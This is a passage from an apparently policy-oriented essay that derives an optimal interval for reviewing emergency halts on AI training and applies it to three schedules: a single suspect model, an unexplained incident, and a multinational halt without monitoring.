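Frequent reviews take up officials' and investigators' time, while rare ones leave chips idle after the work is finished. Suppose the work should take T days, each review costs r, each needless idle day costs c, and the halt can end only at a review. With W days between reviews, there are about T/W of them. The work is equally likely to finish at any point between two reviews, so on average the developer waits half a period for the next one. The total cost is about

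rT/W + cW/2.

Differentiating with respect to W and setting the result to zero gives −rT/W² + c/2 = 0, so the cost is lowest at

W = √(2rT/c).

If the work takes 90 days and each review is as burdensome as 5 idle days, the best interval, W, is √(2 × 5 × 90), or 30 days. The three reviews then count as 15 idle days and the average wait adds another 15, for a total of 30. Reviews every 14 days would bring the total to about 39, and a single review after 90 days would bring it to 50. Any interval from 20 to 45 days keeps the total to at most 32.5 idle days, only 8% above the minimum.

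At each review, the authority might also let the halt lapse by mistake, and the expected harm from this can easily exceed the cost of the meeting. With the earlier invented figures ($10 million per idle day and a 10% chance of $100 billion of harm), a 4% chance of wrongly letting the halt lapse adds $400 million of expected harm per review, or 40 idle days. Adding these to the original 5 raises r to 45 idle days. W then rises from 30 days to √(2 × 45 × 90), or 90 days, so an authority that doesn't trust itself to renew should review a third as often.

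At each review, the authority can repeat the calculation with the work that remains, so it does not need to set the length of every renewal when the halt begins. If each review still means 5 idle days, the renewal should be 20 days when 40 days of work remain and 40 days when 160 remain. Renewals should therefore get shorter as investigators get closer to an answer and longer when they keep finding new questions.

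The formula's biggest weakness is its assumption that a halt can end only at a review. If officials can and do lift the halt as soon as testers clear the model, they avoid most of the time lost waiting for a review, and longer periods become better. The formula also treats T as known and unaffected by W, although investigators may work faster before a deadline or let the work expand to fill a long period. Finally, it gives reviews no value beyond ending the halt, but a good review might reveal that investigators were asking the wrong question.

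It also leaves out rivals, whose progress makes later idle days more damaging than early ones. This is a reason to review the halt more often as time passes.

### Three schedules

When people know what they are looking for, the timing condition, W ≥ A + E + D, gives a minimum for the first period. The table applies it to three emergencies. Most of the ranges for access and investigation are those given earlier for company tests and incidents. For one company, the time to decide is three to seven days, because the test-ban Council has three or four, the AI Kill Switch Act would give an official five, and inconclusive results deserve a little longer. For several governments it is 30 days, which is how long the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty gives its Executive Council to approve an emergency change.

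A review has to begin at least D days before the last day of a period, so the table subtracts the longest value of D from each end date.

| | One model with a suspected dangerous capability | An incident of unknown cause | Many countries with no monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access (A) | 0–2 days | 7–35 days | 7–35 days |
| Investigation (E) | 21–42 days | 35–91 days | 6–15 days |
| Decision (D) | 3–7 days | 3–7 days | 30 days |
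| Total | 24–51 days | 45–133 days | 43–80 days |
| First period | 51 days | 70 days | 80 days |
| Each renewal | 28 days | 35 days | 140 days |
| First review begins by | Day 44 | Day 63 | Day 50 |
| Later reviews begin by | Day 72 | Days 98 and 133 | Days 190 and 330 |

For a halt on one suspected model, the schedule assumes that evaluators already work inside the company and need three to six weeks to measure the model's full ability with expert attackers. A first period of 51 days is long enough for the slowest combination. Choosing the top of the range causes fairly little disruption, because the halt stops only one training run and the authority can lift it early. Testers could finish rerunning existing tests by about day 16 and report then, much as nuclear inspectors report on day 25. If the answer is still unclear on day 44, a 28-day renewal allows three more weeks of named tests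 and a week to decide.

If evaluators were not already in place, access could take five weeks instead of two days, and 51 days would be too few. The authority could count the 51 days from the day testers receive a working checkpoint, so that a developer that argued about access would only lengthen its own halt.

**An incident of unknown cause.** Covering the full range for an unexplained incident would require a first period of 133 days, which would be hard to justify. Investigators may never find a single cause, and somebody should decide well before day 133 whether better safeguards are enough to restart training without finding one. A first period of 70 days allows one week for access, eight weeks for investigation (the length in METR's agreement with Anthropic), and one week for the decision. If access takes five weeks, only four weeks remain for investigation, and a renewal is almost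 certain.

By day 63 the investigators should be able to list the questions still open. Each 35-day renewal gives them four weeks to work on those questions and officials a week to decide. Two renewals extend the halt to day 140, just past the slowest estimate. On day 70, up to 63 days of work could remain. For that much work, the formula gives 25 days between reviews if mistaken lapses are no concern, and 75 if each review counts as 45 idle days. We chose 35, closer to the lower figure, because the investigation is likely to change direction as new records arrive. Any renewal beyond day 140 should need a stronger case, as an extension beyond day 60 does under the test-ban treaty.

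**Many countries with no monitoring.** If many countries halt training with no monitoring in place, the first period can establish only whether known data centres have stopped. The 6 to 15 days for investigation come from the earlier invented example of visiting 100 sites. The range for access is based on cooperative companies and is probably too short for rival states. Even if that range held, 80 days would be far less than the one to two years needed for Plan A's verification technology.

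Each renewal should therefore depend on one part of the monitoring system being in place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes first giving inspectors continuing physical access to chips, while engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that could later reduce the number of inspections. Governments could make this access at every declared large site the condition for the renewal they review by day 190. By day 330, they could require chip production to be tracked closely enough that new chips go only to monitored data centres, which *The Closing Window* lists as another element of such a system.

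For a year of such work, the formula gives 60 days between reviews at the lower review cost and 181 at the higher one. Within that range, 140 days is based on Gan's model, in which a country that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader after 12 months. The second 140-day renewal ends on day 360, just before that could happen. If the monitoring still doesn't work at the review on day 330, governments that renew again would be relying on trust just as a hidden training run could become decisive.

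If renewal needed approval under the draft treaty, the United States or China could end the halt on day 80 with a veto. Under the test-ban treaty's rule for day 25, the halt would continue unless a majority voted to stop it, which in a council of two means both members. A government that wanted to resume training would then have to withdraw from the agreement openly.
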